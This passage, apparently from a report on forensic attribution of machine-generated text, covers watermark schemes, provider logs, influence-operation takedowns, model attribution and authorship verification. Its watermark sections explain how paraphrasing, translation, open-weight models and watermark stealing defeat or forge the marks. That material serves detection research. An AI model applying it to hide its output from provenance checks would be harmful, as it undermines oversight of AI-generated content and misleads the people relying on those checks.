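LR is the likelihood ratio for each text. A method that always gives a ratio of 1 provides no information and has a Cllr of 1. Perfect evidence would give a Cllr of 0, and a value above 1 means that the ratios are more misleading than informative. The penalty grows with the size of the mistake. A human text with a ratio of 5 adds 2.6 to the sum used to calculate the average for human texts, while one with a ratio of 1,000 adds about 10. To see how much of the Cllr comes from poor calibration, the examiner can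 rescale the ratios as favourably as possible without changing their order and calculate Cllr again. The drop is due to poor calibration, and the remainder is due to overlap between the two sets of scores.

A good average can hide poor calibration in one genre. Kirichenko found that the gap between the classifier's predicted probabilities and the actual frequencies averaged about 6 percentage points over the eighteen divisions of the collection, but was 20 points when the training texts included no SEO copy. Calibration is therefore worth checking separately for each relevant kind of text if there are enough examples.

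Normalisation methods from 2026 may reduce the amount of material needed. They are methods for authorship comparison, in which an examiner asks whether the same person wrote two texts. *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* (2026) describes the likelihood ratio in such comparisons as similarity divided by typicality, meaning how closely the texts match relative to how common such a match would be. Some scoring methods overstate the evidence when texts are long or repetitive, and examiners usually correct this by fitting a calibration model to extra texts resembling the case. The new methods adjust the score directly and perform about as well as logistic regression. They might save an examiner from fitting a calibration model, but the examiner would still need comparison texts of known authorship to calculate a Cllr for the case. The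 examiner would also have to show that the adjustment works on a detector's scores, which measure something different.

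## Watermarks, provider records and account investigations

A detector can only estimate how much a text resembles a model's work. The company that ran the model may have much better evidence, such as a pattern it hid in the text, a saved copy, or a record of which account requested it. An outside examiner cannot produce this evidence and usually has to persuade the company to supply it or a court to order its release.

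### The green-list watermark

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known scheme. Before the model picks each token, software feeds a secret key and the previous token into a random number generator, which puts a share γ of the vocabulary on a green list and the rest on a red list. The software then adds a fixed bonus to the green tokens' scores. A bonus of 2 multiplies a green token's weight by about 7.4, so if "work" is the only green word after "I really enjoyed your", its probability rises from 25% to 71%. Because the lists depend on the previous token, the software doesn't favour the same few words throughout the text.

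Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens. A person who knows nothing of the key will land on green about γ of the time. For a text of T tokens, the test is

z = (green tokens − γT) ÷ √(Tγ(1 − γ))

If γ is 0.25, an unmarked 200-token email would contain 50 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of √37.5, or about 6.12. An email with 90 green tokens would have a z-score of 40 ÷ 6.12 ≈ 6.5. The probability that an unmarked email of that length contains at least 90 green tokens is less than one in a billion.

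This error rate is calculated mathematically and hardly depends on who the writer is, because a Polish clerk's English should contain green tokens as often as a novelist's. The calculation assumes that the tokens are independent. A text that repeats one phrase twenty times also repeats its green tokens, so a careful tester counts each distinct pair of neighbouring tokens only once.

Editing weakens the watermark. If somebody rewrites the second half of the email in their own words, the expected count falls to about 70 and z to 3.3. An unmarked text reaches that about once in a thousand times, so an inbox with 9,800 human emails would produce about ten false alarms. Short texts are also harder to detect, since a 20-token message with the same proportion of green tokens as the unedited email has a z of only 2.1.

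Predictable wording is also hard to watermark. If the model gives one red token a probability of 99%, that probability is still at least 93% after the green tokens receive their bonus.

### SynthID-Text and its use

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes Google's scheme, SynthID-Text. To choose each token, the software draws several candidates from the model's own probabilities, with no bonus added, and pairs them off in a knockout tournament. In each round, the key and the last few tokens determine a value of 0 or 1 for every candidate. The candidate with the higher value wins, and ties are broken at random. To test a text, the key holder checks whether its tokens have high values more often than chance would explain.

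An unmarked token has a value of 1 half the time. With one round and two draws, both draws after "I really enjoyed your" would be the same word 43.5% of the time, and the round would then have no effect. Overall, the winner would have a value of 1 about 64% of the time. For the daughter's name, where twenty names are equally likely, this rises to 74%. The real system runs many rounds, which strengthens the signal. Averaged over the random values, each word keeps the probability that the model gave it, so the watermark need not make the writing worse. Google compared marked and unmarked text across nearly 20 million Gemini responses and found no significant difference in users' ratings.

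Google uses SynthID-Text in its Gemini app and has released the code for other developers to use in their models. In May 2025 it announced a detection portal, open at first to a limited group including journalists and researchers. OpenAI said in August 2024 that it had built an accurate text watermark but was withholding it, partly because translating a text or rewording it with another model could defeat the watermark, and partly because the tool might stigmatise non-native English speakers who use ChatGPT as a writing aid.

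### What a mark is worth as evidence

A missing watermark is only weak evidence that a person wrote the text. If 30% of the generated texts in a case come from a provider that marks its output, and the mark survives in 90% of those, the test will find no mark in 73% of generated texts and in practically all human ones. The likelihood ratio of generated to human authorship is then about 0.73, which barely favours a human author.

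Watermarking is largely ineffective for open-weight models because the software that picks the tokens adds the watermark, and anyone who downloads a model can run it with software that doesn't. In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2024) built the watermark into the parameters by training models to produce watermarked text themselves, but further training on ordinary text removed it.

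A watermark is usually strong evidence, but someone may have forged it. Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024), in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, learned to imitate several green-list schemes by studying the output of watermarked models. Their forgeries succeeded more than 80% of the time and cost under $50. A forger may not need to learn the pattern, because changing three words of a watermarked 200-token email can reverse its meaning while barely changing the z-score.

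Forgery matters most for attribution, because someone might plant a watermark to discredit a provider or to make a rival's honest statement look like chatbot output. A positive test therefore supports only the conclusion that much of the wording came from a system that uses the key or from someone able to imitate its watermark. It does not identify the account unless the provider gives each customer a different key.

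### Searching stored outputs

A provider that stores its output can search it for a suspect text instead of using statistical detection. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*. The provider converts the suspect text and each stored output into a form that captures meaning or vocabulary, then flags the text if the closest match is similar enough. In a database of 15 million outputs, the search found between 80% and 97% of paraphrased texts at a false positive rate of 1%. DetectGPT, the curvature method, caught 70% of one model's output before paraphrasing and about 5% afterwards.

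A match in a provider's log proves that the system produced the text, but a person may still have written it. If a user pastes in a letter written by a person and asks for corrections, the log will contain an output almost identical to the original. The examiner therefore needs to see the prompt and check that the output is older than the earliest known copy of the text. Even then, a match on a short, common phrase such as "Thanks, see you on Tuesday" is worthless as evidence.

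Privacy is the bigger obstacle. If anyone could search the database, an employer could check whether an employee had drafted a complaint with a chatbot, or an abusive husband could look for a letter to a lawyer. This is a good reason to let only providers run the searches, with legal supervision when outsiders request them.

### Retention and legal requests

Providers also delete records over time. Under its 2025 policies, OpenAI normally removed a chat within 30 days of the user deleting it, with exceptions for legal and security reasons, and some business customers could arrange for it to store nothing. In the same year, Anthropic began keeping chats for up to five years if users let it train on them, and otherwise kept its 30-day limit for deleted chats. An investigator who spends two months on stylometry before contacting the provider may find the best evidence already deleted. In the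 US, the Stored Communications Act lets the authorities ask a covered provider to preserve records for 90 days, renewable once, while they apply for a warrant or court order. OpenAI's policy requires US law enforcement to get a warrant for the content of chats, but only a subpoena or similar order for basic account details.

A request for a provider's records should be narrow, such as one for a single customer's chats between 1 and 10 October, identified by the address registered to the account. A request to find out who generated a particular email may require a search through every customer's chats, and the provider has good grounds to resist it. A firm that has received a fraudulent email cannot obtain a warrant, but it can report the email to the police and the provider, or sue and seek the records through the court.

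Forbes reported in October 2025 on what appeared to be the first known US warrant asking OpenAI to identify the user behind particular prompts. The suspected administrator of a child abuse website had told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT and shared harmless exchanges, including a humorous poem. Investigators used those exchanges to ask for the account's records. They had enough other information to identify a suspect without the records, so the case shows that investigators can make such a request, but not that it would have been enough to identify the suspect on its own.

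Civil courts have ordered disclosure on a much larger scale. In *The New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI, a magistrate judge ordered the company in May 2025 to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted. That duty ended in September. In November the judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. Such a sample can help show what a model tends to write, but it is of little use for finding an operator because identifying details must be removed before it is handed over.

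Users may also have copies of their conversations with a model. Agents seized one defendant's exchanges with Claude in a search, and in February 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled that attorney–client privilege did not protect those exchanges.

### The Burke Institute accounts

A provider investigating its own accounts can start with a user and then find the texts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes such a case, which the company disclosed on 25 August. The case began with generated social media posts and widened to the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" whose website listed an address in Israel.

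The operators wrote their prompts in Russian, asked mostly for comments in English, and told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clue that they were Russian. They connected through VPNs, which disguise a user's location, because OpenAI does not allow access from Russia. Readers of the finished posts would not have seen the prompts or the VPN connections.

OpenAI matched the accounts' output to posts on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. Some posts came from accounts with the institute's name and logo, others from supposedly ordinary users who mainly posted its articles. One operator also wrote German posts for a Telegram channel called Lahme Ente ("lame duck"). Another made logos for a dozen channels, including Lahme Ente, and repeatedly asked for summaries of their activity in Russian. Some of the channels promoted the institute. Besides promoting the same cause, the two users worked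 on the same channel, which links them more firmly than similar prose would. OpenAI does not explain what first drew its attention to the posts.

Text detection would have been a poor way to expose the website. OpenAI found that its models had not generated the articles, and that 34 of a sample of 36 came from elsewhere on the internet. Many were real academic work, sometimes under the wrong author's name. A detector that classified these as human-written would have been correct, but a search for copied passages would have been far more useful. Other pages read like machine translations. One referred to Germany's "traffic-light coalition" government as the "Svetofor coalition", using a Slavic word for traffic light. OpenAI's finding covers only its own models, so another company's model could have written or translated some pages.

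Outsiders could check some of the claims. A professor whom the site listed as an expert denied any association with it in an interview for *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* reports that the site listed at least three of the council's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of the institute.

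The institute rejects the accusation. In a statement that Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes, it argues that third parties' use of its name or publications is not in itself evidence of coordination. That is correct, since anyone can generate posts praising an institute. The copied articles are better evidence that the institute was not what it seemed, but they do not show who ran it. OpenAI found traces of a few real people in Israel who may have represented the institute, but says it cannot determine how they, the institute and the Russian operators were related.

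### "Dark Clark" and "Bogus Bylines"

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, covers a Russian operation the company named "Dark Clark" and an Iranian one it named "Bogus Bylines".

The Dark Clark operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to an unknown superior. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI in most cases did not see them use its models to create campaign content. They ran a research platform, the Social Research Center, through a fake persona, Mia Clark. The center's staff in Latin America apparently did not know they worked for Russians. Lautman reports in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (2026) that the center produced more than 60 articles, many of them original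 research. Even a perfect detector of LLM-generated text could have labeled nearly all of those articles as human-written and missed the operation.

Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the operators used ChatGPT to help forge "leaked" documents and script audio recordings, and that some of this material spread online. A detector might have flagged the documents if an investigator had obtained their text, but a recording of someone reading a script would have been harder to detect.

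The internal reports gave OpenAI leads that no published text contained. In one report, the operators claimed to have posed as education officials in Lima in May 2026 and told schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press. But Bot Mutiny notes that the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with. A matching story shows only that the event was reported, and the operators may simply have read about it. The email to the schools, or a school's confirmation that it had received the email, would strengthen the claim.

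The same reports supplied a tentative link to Politology, a Russian network with roots in the operations of the late Yevgeny Prigozhin. The operators claimed credit for activities that others had already tied to Politology, including a false story that Argentina's president had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. They also repeatedly asked ChatGPT about Politology and about Wagner, Prigozhin's mercenary group. Lautman reports that OpenAI could not determine whether the same organisation was behind both sets of activities. The operators could have been taking credit for a rival's work and asking about that rival out of curiosity.

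Payment records may eventually provide better evidence. Lautman also describes a July 2026 investigation by INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner, which found invoices for ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions in the name of a man who coordinated Politology's activities in the Central African Republic. The investigators did not establish a link between those accounts and Dark Clark. OpenAI could presumably check the invoices against its own billing records, which outsiders cannot do.

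Bogus Bylines relied more on generated prose. Its operators used ChatGPT to refine long English articles about the conflict between the US and Iran, and to draft pitches to editors under seven false names. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that OpenAI traced almost 100 articles to those bylines, in roughly a dozen outlets, dated from July 2025 to October 2026. Since the model refined drafts, at least some of the articles were probably a mix of human and AI writing. Detectors classify such text badly, and honest contributors submit it too.

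Antoniuk reports that the accounts appeared to originate in Iran, mostly used prompts in Persian and connected through VPNs. One fake journalist, "Ervin B. Hoskins", claimed to be American, but according to The Straits Times, X's transparency information linked his account to a "West Asia android app" and Instagram's placed his account in Iran. These records are useful because they do not come from OpenAI, although a determined operator could falsify location data. OpenAI thought the activity was consistent with a firm working for hire, but could not identify the firm.

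Internal paperwork had already exposed operators by June 2025, when GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) reported that Chinese operators were using ChatGPT to write both posts and performance reviews describing that work for their bosses. Provider logs can also contain text that was never published. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a case in which users asked for personal attacks on a Chinese political commentator and the model refused. The request is evidence of what they wanted, whether or not they got the attacks written elsewhere.

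### Other providers, and what they leave out

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a phishing operation by an actor that Anthropic calls GTG-20006. The actor used Claude to research and register domains, set up servers, send phishing emails and monitor which attempts succeeded. Anthropic identified more than 20 target organisations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe. One operator spoke Russian and used the handle "JackPoterz", and the methods and choice of targets were consistent with Russian state espionage. Anthropic says its attribution agrees with public reporting that links the actor to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group. The attribution, as described, does not rely on the wording of the emails.

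Anthropic also warns that technical sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind an attack, because models now let individuals do what once required a skilled team. This weakens the suggestion by Kumarage and colleagues that investigators can infer an operator's expertise from the choice of model.

Anthropic may see an influence operation on Claude "while the operation is still being built", before any post reaches a social platform, the company told WDBO, a US broadcaster. But each company sees only its own part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) credits Anthropic's reporting with letting OpenAI connect an operation on Claude to the actor behind "A2Z", an operation that OpenAI had disrupted the year before.

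Investigators can also use past cases to interpret new ones. When an operation promoting the Newstop Africa brand returned, OpenAI (2025) noted that it again mixed political content with advertising for Russian companies, including unlicensed gambling. OpenAI considered this consistent with a firm that sells covert influence alongside ordinary marketing. Many agencies have mixed clients, so the pattern supports a link to the earlier activity but doesn't prove it.

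Providers choose which of these investigations to publish. Anthropic says that its published cases are its most notable and novel ones and are not typical of misuse. OpenAI says it has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, but that count does not include every operation it found or every one that existed. Nobody can calculate a base rate from such reports. The underlying evidence also stays private. OpenAI did not name the outlets that ran the Bogus Bylines articles, and NPR's reporting identified only two of them. Providers have good access to the evidence but also an interest in how the story looks, so an investigator should check whatever details are public.

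### Laws that require marks

Governments have begun to require some of this evidence. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable as artificial, as far as technically feasible. Standard editing help is exempt. Those who publish generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that it is artificial, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. That exception probably covers many newspapers that use models.

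The Act made these duties applicable from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market until February 2027 to comply with the marking duty. In May 2026, negotiators for the Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on 2 December 2026 instead. Under that deadline, the lack of a mark on text produced in October 2026 by a chatbot covered by the extension would not indicate a breach.

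A voluntary code of practice is meant to explain how providers can comply. Its first draft, published in December 2025, combined signed metadata with invisible watermarks, and added fingerprinting or logging where those were not enough. Logging matters especially for text, because copying a paragraph into an email removes any metadata and a short paragraph can hold only a weak watermark.

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same August date, after a delay, and applies to generative systems with more than a million monthly users. It requires hidden marks and a free detection tool for images, video and audio. It does not cover text, so it does not require any mark that an examiner could look for in the text of a suspect email.

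China's rules, in force since 1 September 2025, cover text. Providers must attach a visible label in many situations, such as when chatbot writing could mislead the public, and put the provider's name or code and a content number in the metadata of generated files. Platforms must check for that metadata and warn readers about suspected generated content. A user can ask for output without the visible label, but the provider must then explain the user's responsibilities and keep records of the request, including who made it, for at least six months. Because the provider holds these records, a fraudster who can remove a label in seconds cannot tamper with them.

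## Identifying which model wrote a text

Provider records can be the best evidence about a suspect text, but an investigator has to know which provider to ask. Model attribution can suggest one. If a fraudulent email reads like Claude's output, the police might send Anthropic a preservation request before the company deletes the chat. Even a rough guess is useful, because a mistaken request wastes little effort. If the text instead resembles the output of Llama or Mistral, open-weight families that researchers have linked to Storm-1516's articles, there may be no provider with a log to search. A watermark would be much stronger evidence of the source than this kind of resemblance.

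Attribution can also help link campaigns to the same operator, but a shared model is weaker evidence the more common it is. Suppose that GPT models write 40% of the generated posts on a platform, and that each operator uses one model for everything. Two campaigns would both use GPT 40% of the time if they had the same operator and 16% of the time if they were unrelated, a likelihood ratio of only 2.5. If the shared model accounted for 1% of generated posts, the ratio would be 100.

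Knowing which model wrote a text is weak evidence of the operator's budget or skill. A privately fine-tuned model would suggest some technical ability, but examiners are least likely to have that kind of model on file.

### Families and versions

Attribution can identify a model family, such as Llama, or a specific version, such as Llama 3.1 70B. The family is usually enough to know which company to send a legal request to, since a company normally runs every version of its own hosted model. The version would be more useful for linking campaigns, but it is much harder to identify.

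In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) gave 799 English prompts to 19 models and trained classifiers to identify which model wrote each answer. The best standard classifier was right 81% of the time when choosing among eight models, each from a different family, compared with 12.5% for guessing. When choosing between two Llama models, it was right 61% to 72% of the time, depending on the pair, compared with 50% for guessing. The hardest pair was the small and large versions of Llama 3.1. Models from different generations were often easier to tell apart than models of different sizes from the same generation.

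Computer code may be an exception. Mikros describes a classifier that identified which of several closely related models, such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, wrote a program with more than 97% accuracy. No comparable result has turned up for prose written by the Llama models.

### Word choice, syntax and layout

The simplest attribution methods resemble stylometric detectors but have one category for each model. The examiner gives the same prompts to every candidate model, counts features of the answers, and trains a classifier on those counts.

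Modarres and colleagues measured how well different features identify the model family behind a text. Layout, punctuation, length and repetition identified the right family 52% of the time, statistics on grammar and vocabulary 61%, and counts of particular words and short character strings 80%. The researchers then cut words from the beginning and end of each answer and removed its formatting, capitals and punctuation. Accuracy fell to 26% with the layout features, but only to 68% with the word and character counts. An examiner should therefore be suspicious of an attribution that rests on headings and bullet points, which disappear when somebody pastes the text into an email.

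Broad measures of style are too coarse to identify which model wrote a text. *Two Birds with One Stone* (2025) trained two simple classifiers on 87 features, including readability, sentiment and moral vocabulary. The classifiers' F1 scores were 42% and 32%.

### Combining style with embeddings

An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a language model computes to represent a text's meaning and wording. *Synergizing Stylometrics with Semantics* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) combines embeddings with stylometry in a system with two paths. One path measures sentence structure and vocabulary and counts grammatical patterns. It also records how much the text changes when another model rewrites it, which is the principle behind RAIDAR. The other path uses the embedding. Each path scores every candidate, and a final layer weighs the two sets of scores.

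The system reached a macro-F1 of 95.6% when choosing among six models and a human author. *Macro-F1* is the unweighted average of the candidates' F1 scores. Lu and colleagues took the texts from *MGTBench* (2023), where the label "WP" refers to stories from the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, but they describe the texts as Wikipedia pages. The examples they print are also fiction. One is a human-written story about a Pokémon battle, which the system attributed to the model StableLM.

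The stylistic path added little on these stories, where the embedding path alone reached 94.3%, but on student essays it raised the score from 89.9% to 94.5%. Huang and colleagues also tested only older models, the versions of ChatGPT, Claude, ChatGLM, Dolly, GPT4All and StableLM available in 2023. All six appeared in both training and testing, and each set of texts used a single prompt template, so the 95.6% is a score on models and a type of task already seen in training.

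### Comparing probabilities

Another approach is to work out which candidate model would have been most likely to write the text. The examiner can compute this directly if the candidates are open-weight models. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) tests whether a particular model or one of a set of alternatives wrote a passage. The test wrongly attributed other models' text to that model at most 2% of the time. In six of eight experiments, it missed no more than 4% of the model's own text, and its errors were concentrated among models of the same family.

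The examiner can't run this test on GPT or Claude without their full token probabilities. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, get round the problem with stand-ins. Their system, ATLAS, starts with one open model and adapts it separately to text from each family, producing a GPT stand-in, a Claude stand-in and so on. Each stand-in gives a probability p to every token of the suspect text. In its simplest form, the score of family k on one token is

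score = product, over every rival family j, of min(pₖ ÷ pⱼ, 1)

Suppose the text contains "I really enjoyed your book", and the GPT, Claude and Gemini stand-ins give "book" probabilities of 60%, 30% and 20%. GPT scores 1 on that token. Claude scores 0.5, because its probability is half of GPT's and higher than Gemini's. Gemini's probability is a third of GPT's and two-thirds of Claude's, so it scores 1/3 × 2/3, or about 0.22. ATLAS averages the scores over all tokens and attributes the text to the family with the highest average.

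Each token's score is limited to between 0 and 1, so a single strange name in a 200-token email can change a model family's average score by at most 0.005. In an experiment with later model versions, this limit raised accuracy from 78% to 83%.

### New topics and new versions

Ko and colleagues also built a benchmark to measure how well attribution works when the topic or model version changes. It contains texts of roughly 90 to 220 words from five model families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama). They trained ATLAS on news, encyclopedia articles, research abstracts and product reviews written by the oldest version of each family in the collection, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6. They then tested it on new topics, on three later versions of each family, and on texts that combined both changes.

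ATLAS was 99.7% accurate on familiar model versions and topics. Its accuracy was 98.0% on patents and forum questions with a different *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. Accuracy fell to 84.3% on later versions, and to 74.3% when the topics and system prompt also changed. The best of nine earlier methods scored 65.3% in that last test. An attribution system therefore goes out of date as providers release new models, and an examiner should ask when its makers last trained it. Retraining need not take much data, because ATLAS reached 80% on later versions with only 1,000 training texts per family.

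The errors were also lopsided. In the hardest test, ATLAS attributed 52.5% of Gemini's texts and 24.2% of GPT's to Claude. Even if it had recognised every Claude text, a "Claude" result would have been only 1.9 times as likely for a text by Claude as for one by Gemini (a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ 0.525). The overall accuracy of 74.3% makes such a result look like much stronger evidence that Claude wrote the text than it is.

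A change of language can reduce attribution performance even more. *Authorship Attribution in Multilingual Machine-Generated Texts* (La Cava, Macko and colleagues, 2025) tested methods on news articles in 18 languages, written by seven models and by people. The best methods reached a macro-F1 of 0.93 when trained on all 18 languages. The best score across the 18 languages was 0.43 with training only in English and 0.68 with training only in Russian. The researchers suggest that Russian's many word endings help a classifier learn patterns that transfer better to other languages. Training and testing used the same models, news genre and headline prompts, so even the lower scores may overstate performance in a real case.

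Wrong attributions of uncertain texts clustered on particular models. In unfamiliar languages, two leading methods trained on English tended to attribute texts to a model called OPT, and when trained on Russian they tended to attribute them to one called Eagle. If a system has such a catch-all category, an attribution to it is weak evidence.

*Who Wrote the Book?* (Shetty, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied attribution in much longer texts. It used 325 books written by ten models, averaging 49,000 words, and tested attribution methods on unfamiliar genres and on models missing from the training set. A classifier that counts short sequences in the text scored a macro-F1 of 0.96 out of 1 on models in its training set, and did nearly as well on new genres.

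TRACE, a method from Shetty and colleagues, uses the small model GPT-2 to measure how uncertain the next token is at each point in a book. It plots each measurement against the next and compares the resulting map with maps of books whose source is known. TRACE needs few training books, but Shetty and colleagues describe adapting it to texts under 10,000 tokens as an open problem, so it is not yet suited to emails. *MultiGhostBench* (2026) extends this kind of test to 928 long texts in six languages, and includes a test on a language absent from training.

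The table compares the main results. The figures for Ko and Modarres and their colleagues are accuracies, and the others are macro-F1 scores as percentages.

| Study | Familiar conditions | New topics, prompts or languages | New versions or models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ko and colleagues | 99.7% | 98.0% | 84.3% |
| Modarres and colleagues | 81% | 68–84% | Not tested |
| Lu and colleagues | 95–97% | 71% | Not tested |
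| La Cava and colleagues, best method | 93% | 43% after training on English only | Not tested |
| Shetty and colleagues, short sequences | 96% | 92% | 28% |
| Shetty and colleagues, TRACE | 91% | 82% | 58% |

The last column covers two different tasks. Ko and colleagues' system had to recognise a new version of a known model family, while Shetty and colleagues' methods had to detect that a book came from none of the known models.

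### When the source is not on the list

A closed-set classifier has to name one of its candidates. Suppose that Grok wrote a 200-token email, and that an examiner has stand-ins only for GPT, Claude and Gemini. The examiner adds up the log-probabilities that each stand-in gives to the email's tokens. In this invented example, the last row is a stand-in that the examiner doesn't have:

| Stand-in | Average per token | Total |
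|---|---|---|
| GPT | −2.10 | −420 |
| Claude | −2.15 | −430 |
| Gemini | −2.20 | −440 |
| Grok (not on the list) | −2.00 | −400 |

The totals for GPT and Claude differ by 10, so the email is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times more probable under the GPT stand-in than under the Claude one. If the examiner initially considers the three candidates equally likely, the probability of GPT is 99.995%. But a stand-in for Grok, which was not one of the candidates, would have made the email about 485 million times more probable than the GPT one did. The classifier's confidence only means that GPT fits better than Claude and Gemini. A longer email from the same source would probably increase that confidence.

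Ko and colleagues trained a version of ATLAS on GPT, Claude and Gemini only, then gave it texts by Grok 4.7. It attributed 92.2% of them to GPT. Even if it labelled all of GPT's own texts correctly, a "GPT" result would have a likelihood ratio of just 1.08 for GPT over Grok. If Grok had written the text, an investigator who asked OpenAI for the matching chat would find none, and might wrongly conclude that the operator had deleted it.

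An open-set method allows the answer "none of these", usually when the best candidate's score falls below a threshold. Ko and colleagues also counted the texts that no stand-in fit better than the unadapted open model did. Rejecting those texts would have excluded 68% of the texts by a Falcon model and 75% of those by a Granite model, but only 0.2% of Grok's. Neither the Falcon nor the Granite model is reported to have been trained on the three families' output. A threshold can catch a model outside the candidate set if it writes unlike every candidate, but can miss one that closely resembles a candidate.

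Shetty and colleagues tested rejection more systematically by leaving out one of their ten models at a time. The classifier that counts short sequences fell from 0.96 to 0.28, because it kept attributing books to models that had not written them. TRACE fell to 0.58, and a variant that had scored 0.96 on familiar models fell to 0.37. These scores are averages over random divisions of the data that gave very different results, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain. TRACE rejected every book by ten unfamiliar human authors, but those came from Project Gutenberg, whose books are mostly old, and a current novel might be harder to reject.

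In casework, an examiner can test the attribution method on texts from several models outside the candidate list and count how often it attributes them to each candidate. The examiner needs these counts to calculate the likelihood ratio for a candidate against an unlisted source, because accuracy on the listed models doesn't show how often the method misattributes text from other models.

### Shared ancestry

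Other models besides Grok also resemble another company's. Developers often train a new model (the student) on the output of an older one (the teacher), a process called *distillation*, and the student can come to write like the teacher. Ko and colleagues tested six distilled models whose teachers were publicly known. For each student, ATLAS attributed between 63% and 94% of the texts to the right teacher. Two students of GPT had started out as Qwen and Llama models, but most of their texts looked like GPT's. OpenAI would have no record of texts that someone generated by running these students on their own computer.

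Some widely used models with no declared teacher gave similar results. ATLAS attributed 85% of Kimi K2.6's texts to Claude and 91% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's to GPT. Because the method could assign texts to only three families, these results are evidence of resemblance but not of distillation.

Student models can be distinguished from their teachers when both are on the list of candidates. Modarres and colleagues distinguished three such pairs with accuracies of 75%, 78% and 99.6%. This is consistent with the results of Ko and colleagues, because a student can differ measurably from its teacher and still resemble it more than it resembles any other candidate. The examiner should therefore add known students to the list, at least the popular ones.

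Fine-tuned descendants cause a similar problem. La Cava and colleagues found Llama 2 and its descendant Vicuna relatively hard to attribute, especially when the test languages were new. Modarres and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models on mathematics problems and varied the strength of the resulting changes. Stronger changes made a model easier to tell from its original, but Llama versions with neighbouring strengths remained almost impossible to tell apart. Shetty and colleagues report that several older methods also confuse models within a family, and that these methods score better if a guess at the right family counts as correct. This is a good reason to report only the family in most cases.

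### Instructions and editing

A model can still be identifiable when it writes under a new persona. Lu and colleagues asked four newer models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, to write as a BBC news editor under identical rules, and their system scored 95.2%. That test was easier than the one with seven candidates, though, because it had only four.

The task can affect attribution much more. Modarres and colleagues' classifier identified the right model family for 95% of answers that argued a case or gave advice, but only 36% when the models rewrote a text and 39% when they combined several sources. The last two tasks fix most of the content, so less of it depends on the model. An operator who has a model rewrite real news articles may therefore be harder to trace than one who asks for original opinion pieces.

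Later editing weakens the signal further. When Modarres and colleagues had a language model paraphrase the answers in full, accuracy fell from 81% to 72%, and also removing formatting and punctuation lowered it to 56%. With only 50 words of such text, accuracy was between 22% and 27%.

Text that mixes human and model writing is harder still to attribute. *OpenTuringBench* (2025), a benchmark built from news headlines and seven open models, includes a test in which the models revise or continue human writing. Ko and colleagues report that ATLAS identified the model for 42% of these texts, compared with 99.8% for ordinary generated articles. If a fraudster pastes in a supplier's genuine letter and asks a model to change only the bank details, nearly all the words the examiner scores will be the supplier's.

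## Identifying the person behind a text a model may have written

The supplier's altered letter could also mislead an examiner who compares its style with the supplier's other writing. Such a comparison helps to show who chose a text's wording, but models have made it much easier for the operator to be someone else.

### Idiolect and authorship verification

An *idiolect* is one person's own version of a language. Forensic linguists assume that each person's idiolect is different and that its habits recur often enough for an examiner to compare texts. A single habit rarely identifies anyone, but a combination of common habits can help, because few people have all of them. Mikros recalls the Unabomber case, in which twelve words and phrases, including "at any rate", "clearly" and "presumably", linked an anonymous manifesto to Ted Kaczynski's writings.

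Mikros explains this with a theory by the linguist Andrea Nini, which holds that people build sentences from chunks that repetition has made automatic, rather than one word at a time. These chunks differ from person to person because everyone has repeated different things. One academic may habitually write "it is known that" and another "it is well established that".

An impostor can easily miss such habits because they are largely unconscious. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) describes the case of Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife Debbie and then emailed her family and friends in her name for almost three years. He copied her frequent use of semicolons, but forensic linguists saw that she used them for a different grammatical purpose than he did.

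In *authorship verification*, an examiner compares one disputed text with texts that a candidate certainly wrote, and estimates how strongly the evidence suggests that the same person wrote them all. Most methods also need reference texts by other people, because the alternative is that somebody else wrote the disputed text.

### LambdaG

*Authorship Verification based on the Likelihood Ratio of Grammar Models* (Nini, Halvani and colleagues, 2024) introduced LambdaG, a method that measures how much better a model of the candidate's grammar predicts the disputed text than models of other people's grammar do.

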